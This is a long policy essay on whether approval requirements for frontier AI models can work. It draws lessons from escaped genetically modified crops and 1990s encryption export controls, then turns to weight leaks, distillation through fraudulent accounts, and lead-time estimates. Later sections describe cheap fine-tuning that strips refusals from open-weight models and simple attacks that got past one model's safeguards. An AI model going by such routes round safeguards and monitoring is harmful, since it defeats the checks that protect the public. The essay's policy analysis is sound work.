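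Farmers sued Bayer, which agreed in July 2011 to pay up to $750 million to settle claims from about 11,000 of them. An environmental group had estimated in 2007 that the contamination cost between $741 million and $1.285 billion worldwide. The settlement covered only American growers, so the group's lower figure does not look exaggerated. Private lawsuits cost Bayer far more than anything USDA imposed.

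### Creeping bentgrass

The lawn company Scotts and Monsanto engineered creeping bentgrass, a grass used on golf courses, to survive the weedkiller glyphosate. Bentgrass lives for years, has tiny seeds and can cross with wild relatives. In 2003 strong winds blew seed out of a trial in Jefferson County, Oregon. Researchers at the EPA found that pollen from the trials had fertilised other bentgrass as far as 21 kilometres away.

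Scotts had also broken its trial conditions in other ways. GAO lists grass that the company allowed to form pollen, plots larger than USDA had authorised, missing records and inadequate borders. In 2007 Scotts agreed to pay $500,000, the legal maximum.

Scotts planted another trial of its genetically modified bentgrass near Parma, Idaho, in 2005 and removed it after the 2006 harvest, according to GMWatch's *Scotts unveils eradication plan for GMO bentgrass*. In 2010, landowners across the Snake River in Malheur County, Oregon, found the grass growing in irrigation ditches. Total Landscape Care's *Genetically modified grass appears likely to keep spreading* reported patches along a 30-mile stretch. The grass tolerated glyphosate, so landowners could not kill it with one of their most useful weedkillers.

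In January 2017, Oregon's senators wrote that efforts to eradicate genetically engineered bentgrass had failed and that inspectors were still checking more than 80,000 acres of farmland in Malheur County, according to Eurasia Review's *Oregon Senators Urge Feds To Reconsider Deregulating Genetically Engineered Plant*. USDA stopped regulating the grass that month anyway, after Scotts had agreed not to sell it (FERN's *USDA deregulates GE bentgrass that escaped field trials*). USDA's plant pest test did not include the costs to people clearing the grass from ditches. In High Country News' *Genetically modified grass creeps across eastern Oregon*, a local landowner complained that the decision had shifted the problem from Scotts to farmers and the irrigation district.

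The grass has so far been a nuisance rather than the disaster some campaigners predicted. The US Fish and Wildlife Service had warned that it could threaten the survival of two endangered plants if it reached Oregon's Willamette Valley, according to Newsweek's *USDA Agrees to Not Regulate Genetically Modified Grass On the Loose*.

### Bt cotton in Gujarat

Bt cotton contains a bacterial gene that makes the plant poisonous to bollworms, the caterpillars that eat cotton bolls. In 2001 the Indian company Mahyco and its partner Monsanto were still waiting for permission to sell it in India. That year bollworms ruined much of the cotton in the state of Gujarat, but a locally sold hybrid called Navbharat 151 did noticeably well. Mahyco tested the plants and found the Bt gene. The illegal crop covered around 10,000 hectares, according to estimates made at the time.

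The national government ordered the crop destroyed, but farmers had already picked and sold much of it, and the state government was unwilling to burn the rest. The crop kept spreading despite the ban, and small producers in rural Gujarat began making new Bt hybrids, according to an essay published by CASI, an India research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

On 26 March 2002, the day after a farmers' rally at which organisers threatened civil disobedience, the government approved three Mahyco-Monsanto hybrids. The political scientist Ronald Herring considers the approval largely a foregone conclusion because he found that the governments of Gujarat and Maharashtra had already given in to the farmers. The approval did not cover Navbharat 151 or its descendants, which farmers kept planting.

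Herring (2007), in *Stealth seeds*, uses the term for engineered seeds that farmers save, cross, repackage and trade beyond the control of regulators or patent holders. He argues that this did more for poor farmers than other ways of spreading the technology would have, though it undermined the rules on safety and ownership. Shah (2005), in *Local and global elites join hands*, accepts that farmers wanted the seed but doubts that its spread was so democratic. In her account, it strengthened the position of the elites who already dominated farming in Gujarat.

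The clearest later harm was that the technology became less effective. In 2010 Monsanto reported that pink bollworms in parts of Gujarat had become resistant to the toxin in its first Bt cotton. The 2002 approval had required growers to plant some ordinary cotton nearby to slow resistance, and illegal seed came with no such requirement. But many farmers who bought legal seed ignored the requirement, so illegal planting was at most part of the cause.

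### Herbicide-tolerant soya in Brazil

Brazil's biosafety commission approved Monsanto's Roundup Ready soya, which tolerates glyphosate, in 1998. The consumer institute IDEC went to court, and an injunction suspended the approval. The injunction was still in force five years later, according to *Genetically Engineered Soybeans* (Schnepf, 2003). edie's *BRAZIL* reported that a court ruling barred Monsanto from selling the seed until the government had written rules on biosafety and labelling.

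The southern state of Rio Grande do Sul borders Argentina, where the modified soya was legal. Farmers from the district of Julio de Castilhos had heard of good yields there and brought seed home to test, a local farm leader recalled in Dawn's *Brazil farmers make first legal GM soya planting*. The new soya let them control weeds with a single spraying, and by the 2002–03 season it covered nearly all of the district's 66,000 hectares of soya. Other farmers bought seed from door-to-door Argentine salesmen, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Brazilians boil over ban on altered beans*. The state government opposed the farmers because it hoped foreign buyers would pay extra for conventional soya.

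In GMWatch's *Brazil and the global battle over GM seeds*, the head of the state's seed producers' association estimated that engineered plants made up 5% of the state's soya in 1997 and 70% in 2002. He had a reason to stress the problem because his members were losing sales to illegal seed, but Dawn also put the share at about 80% in 2003. *Brazil police sampling crops for illicit GM soy* (Sandri, 2003) reported that federal police were taking samples from farm cooperatives in February of that year to test for illegal engineered soya.

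In March 2003, President Lula's new government therefore had to deal with about six million tonnes of illegal soya. At 2.5 tonnes per hectare, the harvest would have covered about 2.4 million hectares, an area larger than Wales. At around $200 a tonne, it was worth more than $1 billion. To enforce the ban, officials would have had to destroy the main income of much of the state. The government instead issued a decree that let farmers sell the harvest but kept the ban for the next season.

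The compromise failed because farmers could replant what they had grown. Conventional seed was also harder to get because many of the companies that sold it had gone out of business. In September Vice-President José Alencar, standing in for Lula, hesitated for three days before signing a second decree, which allowed planting. He acknowledged that it contradicted Brazilian law, according to GMWatch's *GM soya illegal but government approved*. In March 2005 Congress passed a biosafety law that permanently legalised the soya and gave the commission clearer authority over later crops.

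Regulators in the United States, Argentina and several other countries had already approved this soya, so harm to consumers was unlikely. Its environmental effects in Brazil were less certain. IDEC had won in court partly because nobody had studied them beforehand, and farmers who grew the crop illegally were not sending monitoring reports to the government.

### Why some organisms were easier to remove

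Farmers can copy soya easily because the plants mostly fertilise themselves, so saved beans grow into nearly identical plants. One purchase from Argentina could keep a farm in seed for years. Hybrids are harder to copy because each is a cross between two parent lines, and its seed produces uneven and usually weaker plants. Most American maize is hybrid, so when Aventis stopped selling StarLink, few farmers had reason or means to keep growing it. But the seed makers in Gujarat needed only one plant with the gene to start breeding their own hybrids.

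A plant's life cycle also affects how hard it is to remove. Maize and rice die each year and rarely survive for long without a farmer, so clean seed can eventually displace a contaminated crop. Bentgrass is harder to remove because it comes back every spring and spreads without help.

None of these crops could be identified by sight in an ordinary year. Gujarat's illegal cotton stood out only because bollworms had eaten the cotton around it. Inspectors found few of the escapes that GAO listed in the American food and feed supply, or in crops meant for it.

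| Year | Crop | Cause | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | StarLink maize | Pollen, and mixing after harvest | Outside testers |
| 2002 | ProdiGene maize, which made a drug protein | Pollen, and stray plants from an earlier trial | USDA inspectors |
| 2004 | Bt10 maize | Mislabelled seed | Outside testers |
| 2006 | LibertyLink rice 601 | Unknown | Outside testers |
| 2006 | LibertyLink rice 604 | Unknown | Outside testers |
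| 2008 | Event 32 maize | Still under investigation | The developer |

Inspectors could easily spot ProdiGene's maize because it was growing in a field of soybeans. They ordered the company to remove it, but the soybeans went to a grain elevator before it did, and USDA had 500,000 bushels destroyed. Bt10 maize was harder to spot because it looked like the approved Bt11 maize and was labeled as Bt11. Its developer, Syngenta, sold it by mistake for about four years, and farmers may have planted up to 37,000 acres of it.

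An inexpensive test can detect an engineered gene only if the tester knows which gene to look for. After StarLink, the EPA began requiring developers of insect-resistant crops to supply a quick test for the new gene. USDA was slower to change. In 2008 its inspectors still did not routinely test plants around trial fields, and when they suspected an escape, they relied on developers to volunteer a test method. USDA's records from January 2003 to August 2007 list 98 violations or possible violations that could have involved a release into the environment, most of them reported by developers. GAO concluded that nobody knew the real number of escapes.

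Buyers can be more effective than inspectors because they can refuse a whole shipment. Japan and the European Union made rice 601 worth removing without having to find a single American field where it grew. Buyers had less effect in Brazil because China and the European Union had already approved Roundup Ready soya as food and feed. Cotton buyers in Gujarat had even less reason to object because they wanted fibre.

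Monsanto also decided that the point of sale was the best place for control. In September 2003, after years of illegal planting in Rio Grande do Sul, it advertised in local newspapers that it would charge royalties when farmers sold their soya, according to Agência Brasil's *Monsanto says it will charge royalties on transgenetic soybean crop* (2003). Monsanto could not find every bag of saved seed, but the harvest had to pass through far fewer buyers.

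## What happened when encryption software needed an export licence

Encryption software is easy to copy, and it scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export strong encryption software because American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages.

The US government listed encryption as a munition, alongside weapons. The State Department licensed its export on the advice of the NSA. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the department had no deadline and did not have to give reasons, and courts could not review its decisions. A licence usually covered one product for one foreign customer. The Commerce Department had a less restrictive list for goods with both civilian and military uses. Commerce had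 to decide within 120 days, and the government reviewed each product only once. Software companies therefore tried to get their products moved from State's list to Commerce's through a procedure called commodity jurisdiction.

Key length largely determined which list applied. Under a 1992 agreement with the software industry, mass-market programs with 40-bit keys could move to Commerce's list. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. A computer testing 830,000 keys a second would need about 15 days to try every 40-bit key, but more than 2,700 years to try every 56-bit key.

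A National Research Council committee that included former senior officials found no analytical basis for choosing 40 bits and thought it was probably a political compromise. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, doubt that the choice pleased either side. A personal computer of 1992 could break a 40-bit message in about a month, too short a time to protect a company's product plans. But interception equipment must select messages to record within a fraction of a second, so even weak encryption would have been a serious obstacle if a few percent of the world's messages had used it. Encryption with any fixed key length also became easier to break as computers improved.

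### One browser's route to approval

Netscape Navigator, the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, used encryption to protect details such as credit card numbers. To qualify for the easier list, such a program had to use one of two approved ciphers with 40-bit keys. The longer keys that set up each connection could have at most 512 bits, and the program could not let users change either limit. The State Department then sent the company test data and a random key. The company encrypted the data with its product, and officials checked the result against the correct answer. The department had published these conditions in a newsletter and could change them without public comment.

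Netscape made two versions of its browser. The one on its website used 40-bit keys because foreigners could download it. Americans could buy a boxed version with 128-bit keys, but most used the download because it was more convenient.

In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used about 120 workstations to decrypt a message from Netscape's weaker version in eight days. The following January a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also took eight days, using a single $83,000 computer. Tech Monitor reported that Netscape then needed months of negotiation to let even US citizens and residents download the stronger version, because officials feared that foreigners would download it too. Anthropic shut down two models in June 2026 because of the same difficulty in telling foreign users from American ones.

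In June 1997 the Commerce Department, which by then handled most encryption licensing, let Netscape export a browser with 128-bit encryption, but only for connections to certified servers (Netscape, 1997). Microsoft announced a licence the same day for 128-bit connections between banks and their customers (Microsoft, 1997). An Israeli company had already announced an add-on that gave foreign Netscape users full-strength encryption, in a press release that Farber forwarded to his mailing list (*Strong Encryption for International Versions of Netscape*, 1996). Netscape could offer the strong browser to ordinary users worldwide only after the rules changed in January 2000, according to InternetNews' *Netscape Goes International with Strong-Encryption Browser*.

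### PGP and the dropped investigation

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, a free program for encrypting email. Its keys were far longer than the export rules allowed. In June 1991 he gave it to two friends to put online. One of them posted it on Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion groups, and marked it "US only" at Zimmermann's request. Zimmermann recalls in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* (2001) that he thought the label controlled where the posting went, but it was only advice. Volunteers around the world soon offered to improve the program, and by September 1992 they had helped him produce a second version in about ten languages.

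US Customs took an interest shortly afterwards, and federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for violating the export law. They dropped the case on 11 January 1996 and refused to say why, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation*. So no court decided whether he had exported anything. Zimmermann wrote in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* (2021) that he had wanted PGP to spread worldwide, but could not say so during the investigation because it would have helped prove intent. He also thinks the investigation made the program more popular.

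### The same code in a book and on a disk

In 1994 an engineer named Philip Karn asked the State Department whether it controlled the export of *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several strong ciphers. Source code is a program in the form that programmers write and read. On 2 March the department replied that it did not, according to *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1996). A week later Karn asked about a disk containing the same code, and the department classified the disk as a munition. It noted that the disk, unlike the book, stored each program in a separate file.

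Karn appealed, and in October the U.S. Department of State (1994) confirmed that the disk was a "defense article". It rejected a second appeal in June 1995. Karn sued and lost in the district court. After the Commerce Department took over, it also kept the disk under export control. Lewis, the official responsible, wrote that the department's rules fully satisfied the constitution.

The disk saved a foreign programmer some typing, but only one person had to type or scan the book before everyone else could copy the result. *PGP Source Code and Internals* (Zimmermann, 1995) printed the whole of PGP. In it, Zimmermann explained that the government would find it politically difficult to ban a book that anyone could find in a library. MIT Press set the code in a typeface that a scanner could read easily, and the government did not challenge the book.

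### Products made abroad

American companies argued that the controls simply gave their business to foreigners. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. Of these, 139 came from Britain and 104 from Germany. At least 167 of the 805 used ciphers stronger than DES, the American government's 56-bit standard.

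Hoffman and colleagues also cite Brokat, a German company that had barely existed four years earlier. It won half of Europe's internet banking market by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers.

Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the survey, and two of its authors worked for a security software company. The survey also counts products regardless of how many people used them. Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign products to be about as good as American ones. The National Research Council had been less impressed by the brochures for an earlier version of the list. One British product accepted a single-character key, which an attacker could guess almost at once. But the council did not think specialised American products were better on average.

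### Code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in February 1995. The First Amendment protects free speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means making people get official permission before they speak.

In May 1999 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, ruled two to one for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The rules let officials refuse a licence whenever an export might be inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, a standard she thought hardly limited them. Officials had 90 days to decide, but they could avoid the deadline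 by referring a case to the president, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

Fletcher stressed that the ruling was narrow. It did not treat all software as speech, and it left open the status of object code, the version a computer runs, which resembles model weights more closely than source code does. A licensing law with clear criteria, firm deadlines and quick access to a judge might also have survived her objections. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, arguing that most people want to use encryption code rather than read it. He thought Bernstein might still win a claim limited to his own academic work.

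Fletcher's opinion stood for less than five months before the court withdrew it on 30 September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case (Chief Judge Hug, 1999, *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*). People still quote the opinion, but it is not binding precedent. The government then changed the rules, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back without rehearing it. The case ended in July 2003, when the district judge ruled that Bernstein lacked standing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

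Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption code on his course website. Officials let him export a printed textbook chapter containing code, but said that an electronic copy could need a licence. In April 2000 the appeals court for the Sixth Circuit ruled in *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. Chief Judge Boyce Martin (2000) added that courts should consider what the code can do when they judge a restriction, and that national security can outweigh free speech interests. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it. Martin did not decide whether the licensing rules met that test, and sent the case back for the lower court to consider the new version of the rules.

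### From licences to notification

The government relaxed its export controls in steps. It first offered easier exports to companies that would build in "key recovery", a way for officials with legal authority to obtain a user's key.

| Date | What companies could export more freely | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Mass-market software with 40-bit keys | State Department test |
| January 1997 | Products with 56-bit keys | A promise to develop key recovery within two years |
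| September 1998 | Products with 56-bit keys, and stronger ones for certain users such as insurers | No promise of key recovery |
| January 2000 | Retail products with keys of any length | One review, with permission to ship after 30 days if officials had not replied |
| January 2000 | Publicly available source code | Notice to the Commerce Department |
| July 2000 | Most products for the European Union and other close partners | A request for review, but no wait for the result |

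The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes how the controls changed up to 1999. Under the 2000 rules, companies still needed licences for many sales to foreign governments, and could not use the new exceptions when exporting to countries that the United States considered sponsors of terrorism.

Diffie and Landau attribute the retreat mainly to internet commerce, which created demand for encryption, and to open-source software, which had no single manufacturer to regulate. Politics affected the timing. By 1999 a bill to relax the controls had passed five committees of the House of Representatives. The administration changed the rules itself, which avoided a law that would have taken the decision away from it and kept the Bernstein case from reaching the Supreme Court.

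Companies must still submit certain products for review, including some network equipment and code-breaking tools, and need a licence to export to some government customers and embargoed countries. Since March 2021, people who publish encryption source code have had to notify the government only if the code uses non-standard cryptography.

### What the controls delayed

Export controls had a considerable effect on the encryption that came with browsers and operating systems, which is what most people used instead of installing special software to encrypt their messages. Even so, a common lesson drawn from this history is that governments cannot license software. In *Prepared Testimony of Roberta R. Katz* (1996), Netscape's general counsel told Congress that the controls did not achieve their stated objectives, and the example of PGP supports her claim.

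American software companies made about half their sales abroad. Selling a stronger version at home and a weaker one abroad meant marketing and supporting two products, and companies couldn't be sure that officials would approve the foreign one. Many therefore sold the weaker version to everyone. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with 40-bit encryption, which American customers could replace with something stronger with some effort. The FBI told the National Research Council that the controls might well have slowed the spread of encryption even inside the United States, where no law restricted it.

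Foreign companies were slow to replace the restricted American products. In January 1996 a study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no general-purpose software with encryption from a foreign manufacturer. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, concede that the policy worked for 40 of its 50 years. Americans could buy the 128-bit Navigator browser by early 1996, but most foreign users had to wait roughly four years, until 2000, unless they found an add-on or were dealing with a bank.

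The controls only partly explain this. Few people used encryption in the United States either, and the National Research Council thought that lack of interest in security was probably part of the reason. The controls also did little against the most important intelligence targets, since major powers designed their own ciphers. Licensing worked against identifiable companies with foreign customers to lose, and it mostly slowed the adoption of encryption by ordinary people. That still helped the NSA, because an encrypted message attracts attention when few others are encrypted.

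### The cost of export-grade ciphers

The weak ciphers outlasted the rules that had required them. Web servers and browsers kept supporting them for compatibility with old software, and many operators never switched them off. In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK. An attacker who could intercept a connection could trick the browser and the website into using a 512-bit "export-grade" key, the limit from the 1992 conditions, and then break that key with about $100 of rented computing power. More than a third of websites with trusted security certificates were vulnerable at first. Two months later another team disclosed Logjam, a similar attack on a different method of agreeing on keys, which affected about 8% of the million most popular web domains.

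Programmers share the blame, because FREAK also relied on a bug that made browsers accept a weak key they had not requested. But those weak keys would not have existed without the export rules. FREAK exposed American users as well as foreign ones, 15 years after the government had stopped requiring weak encryption, and the researchers demonstrated it on the NSA's website.

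## What copying of model weights does to an approval requirement

An approval requirement for frontier models would have the same weakness as the encryption controls, because it would bind only those required to seek approval. Uncontrolled copies of a model, or equally capable rival models, can appear in four ways as the model moves from training to use.

| Route | When it can happen | What an approval rule can still control |
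|---|---|---|
| Leak or theft | From the start of training | Security, and how many organisations hold a copy |
| Imitation | Once outsiders can use the model | Who gets an account, and how the developer watches for bulk collection of answers |
| Publication | When the developer releases the weights | Everything before the release and very little after it |
| Independent development | At any time | Only developers within the authority's reach |

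### Leaks and theft

The weights exist as a file long before a developer applies to release anything. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in 2023 after Meta had given copies to outsiders, and in January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a version of one of its models. Theft from a developer's own servers is harder to count. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer might not notice, and if it did, it would have commercial reasons to keep quiet.

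The chance of a leak rises with the number of organisations that hold the weights. If n organisations hold them and each has the same independent chance p of leaking them in a year, the chance that none does is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The 2% in the table is an assumption, because nobody has a complete record of leaks from which to estimate the real figure.

| Holders | Yearly chance for each | At least one leak in a year | At least one leak in three years |
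|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 6% |
| 5 | 2% | 10% | 26% |
| 20 | 2% | 33% | 70% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 10% | 26% |

An authority could therefore get about the same benefit by cutting the number of holders from 20 to five or by making each of the 20 four times as secure. If security varies among holders, it could do better by taking the weights away from the least secure one. With 19 holders at 1% and one at 20%, the combined yearly chance is 34%, and removing the weights from that one holder cuts it to about 17%.

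The formula overstates the risk if holders share weaknesses, for example because they all use one cloud provider. Leaks would then tend to happen together, and years with no leak would be more common. Customers of a hosted model do not count as holders, so a developer can go from five trusted partners to 500 without raising n, although it then has more accounts to watch for imitation.

### Imitation

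A developer can imitate a stronger model without obtaining its weights file by collecting a large number of the model's answers and training its own model on them. This technique is called distillation. The resulting model has different weights but some of the same abilities. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model in breach of the terms of service.

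American politicians and companies have repeatedly accused Chinese developers of this. In 2025 a House committee judged it highly likely that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, described a similar accusation by OpenAI in February 2026. In a joint report on Chinese open-weight models published on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China wrote that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to harvest answers from American models. The accusers all have an interest in tighter controls or weaker competitors, and none of this shows how much of the Chinese models' ability came from imitation.

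Distillation, or training one model to imitate another, may also copy some abilities better than others. The British and American testing institutes jointly examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot, and found it well behind the leading American models at hacking. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the gap.

An authority could approve a hosted release on the condition that the developer verify its customers and look for accounts that collect answers in bulk, but it could not reverse what an imitator's model had already learned from those answers.

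### Publication and independent development

An authority may have only a short time to act, as it did with Moonshot's next model. The company opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to users of its own apps on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. It kept to that date. An authority with power over Moonshot could have stopped the release of the weights during those 12 days, but not afterward.

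No American authority had that power, and an American approval law would not provide it. How much this weakens such a law depends on why Chinese developers are so close behind. According to The News, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, credits China's open ecosystem with letting it innovate near the frontier despite limited computing power. The House Select Committee on the CCP concluded in April 2026 that China could not have a competitive AI industry without Western supplies: imported chipmaking equipment, restricted American chips that Chinese firms use through cloud services in other countries, and capabilities taken from American laboratories. *China Gets Restricted AI Chips Via Smuggling, House Panel Says* (Pearson, 2026) reports that the committee also accused China of smuggling chips.

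If the committee is right, the United States could delay foreign equivalents of its models by policing chips and accounts, and refusing a release would achieve more. If the commission is closer to the truth, equivalents will keep arriving whatever American officials decide. Both explanations are probably partly right, since a developer can take shortcuts and still do a great deal of original work.

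### Withdrawing a hosted model and recalling a published one

A company withdraws a hosted model by no longer accepting requests for it on its servers or by sending them to another model, and every app that relies on the withdrawn model loses access at once. Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users on the day Lutnick's letter arrived.

A company that has published weights can delete them from its website and ask sites such as Hugging Face to do the same. Cloud companies can stop offering the model. These steps make the weights harder for new users to get, but anyone who already has a copy can keep using it and pass it on.

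The House committees compare the problem with telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove from American networks. That equipment was in places someone could visit, but a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without telling customers where it came from. The committees think these adapted copies are far harder to trace.

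### Safeguards that users can remove

An authority might approve an open-weight model partly because it refuses dangerous requests. Those refusals come from training, and further training can remove them. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost of removing them at a few thousand dollars of computing power, a tiny fraction of what it costs to train a frontier model. Users could therefore replace the approved model with a less safe version the same week.

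Some open models have weak safeguards even before anyone modifies them. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested a model that the Chinese company Zhipu had released with open weights. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but the two governments' institutes similarly found that Kimi K3 helped testers with offensive hacking without objecting.

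For Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot instead removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, to reduce the dangerous knowledge that anyone could unlock. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's test of how well the model could exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
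| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but erased only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. An attacker who wanted the missing skill could download DeepSeek's model instead. Someone with suitable data could also train the skill back in, though that would probably take more work than removing refusals.

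Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that, even with the cuts, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three simulated networks. Anthropic had kept Mythos 5 from general sale in June because of those abilities. Moonshot's approach is still worth copying because it makes the published file less dangerous, but an authority should not accept it as a substitute for testing the abilities that remain.

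### What stays within an authority's reach

Copying a large model is much easier than running it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly 3 trillion weights. Even compressed to half a byte per weight, the file takes up about 1.5 terabytes. Holding it in working memory requires at least eight AI chips with 192 gigabytes each, and serving many people at once requires more. Few people own such a machine, but anyone can rent one by the hour.

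Large-scale hosting is therefore the easiest thing to control after publication. An authority could forbid cloud companies to offer an unapproved model to the public, or require them to know who is renting very large numbers of chips. An attacker running thousands of copies at once would need a data centre, whose operator might notice, but one who needed a single copy for a few days could hide among ordinary customers. Controls on computing power would also be better at stopping someone from training a new frontier model, which is an enormous project, than from removing an existing model's refusals, which costs about as much as a used car.

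A government can also enforce rules against businesses that use models openly. The House committees looked at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. All three had used Chinese open-weight models for work such as customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. The committees recommend barring such models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Companies like these would probably comply because they could lose contracts. Chinese developers rely on the same pressure when their licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

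Liability works best before publication. A large American company that expects lawsuits over a model's misuse has a reason to test it carefully before releasing the weights. After publication, the person who modified the weights may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay, and a court would have to decide how much of the harm to blame on the original developer. None of these measures would have deterred whoever broke into several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. According to public reports that the House committees cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

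### How much time a refusal buys

If an equally capable model appears elsewhere after L months, refusing a release prevents at most L months of the harm it targets. Suppose a model, if released, would cause 10 units of harm a month for 24 months, or 240 in total. If an equally capable model appears after five months, the refusal prevents at most 50 units, about a fifth of the total.

Several groups have estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones, which gives a rough value for L when an authority blocks publication of a closed model's weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal score. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses its own index of general ability, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version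 of that index for hacking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the gap from the length of the tasks models can complete. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses the institute's own hacking tests.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability, November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka, Amazon Ergo | General ability, December 2026 | 175 days |
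| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, GLM-5.3 | Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months in hacking ability. In December 2026 it reported that the shorter gap had broadly held. The release dates of the two models it compared are consistent with this, since Moonshot published the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5.

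These figures could be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. Raschka points out that companies may also reach a score months before they release the model that achieves it. The gap could widen again if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best weights. The House committees cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

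For some releases L is zero. Amazon published the weights of Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, on 1 December. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had been available for almost four weeks by then and scored higher on Raschka's index, 337 against 323. If an American authority had refused to approve Ergo because of its general ability, anyone could have downloaded the stronger Kimi model instead. A refusal might still have made sense if Ergo were unusually good at something dangerous that Kimi did badly.

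### What defenders can do in the meantime

A delay prevents more harm than the simple formula implies if people use the time to prepare. In the example, suppose defenders spend the five months repairing software and reduce the harm in the remaining 19 months by 30%. That prevents another 57, bringing the total to 107 out of 240, with just over half of it coming from the repairs.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted it for this purpose, giving access to selected defenders. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. About five months later, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 gave everyone else a comparable ability to build complete attacks.

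But once a flaw is found, someone still has to write a fix, and users have to install it. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks for six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Software makers therefore need to deliver updates faster, but many hospitals and factories run systems that they cannot update quickly.

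People disagree about how bad it would have been to have no head start. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his earlier argument that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had published the Mythos weights in April. He had expected more security incidents as existing trouble accelerated, but not a disaster. He noted that GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month with little visible change. By 30 October, after a wave of critical software flaws had been disclosed, he largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it.

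Lambert's evidence is useful but does not quite test his claim. Defenders had had five months with Mythos by the time GLM-5.3 came out, so the mild effects of GLM-5.3 may be partly due to their work. Publishing the Mythos weights in April would have given attackers and defenders its abilities on the same day.

Five months would also be much less useful against other dangers, such as a model that could help someone make a pathogen. A software company can write and send out a fix within days, but even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were developed exceptionally fast, were authorised about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. The delay from refusing to approve such a model might end well before any defence was ready.

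### Whether to exempt open-weight models

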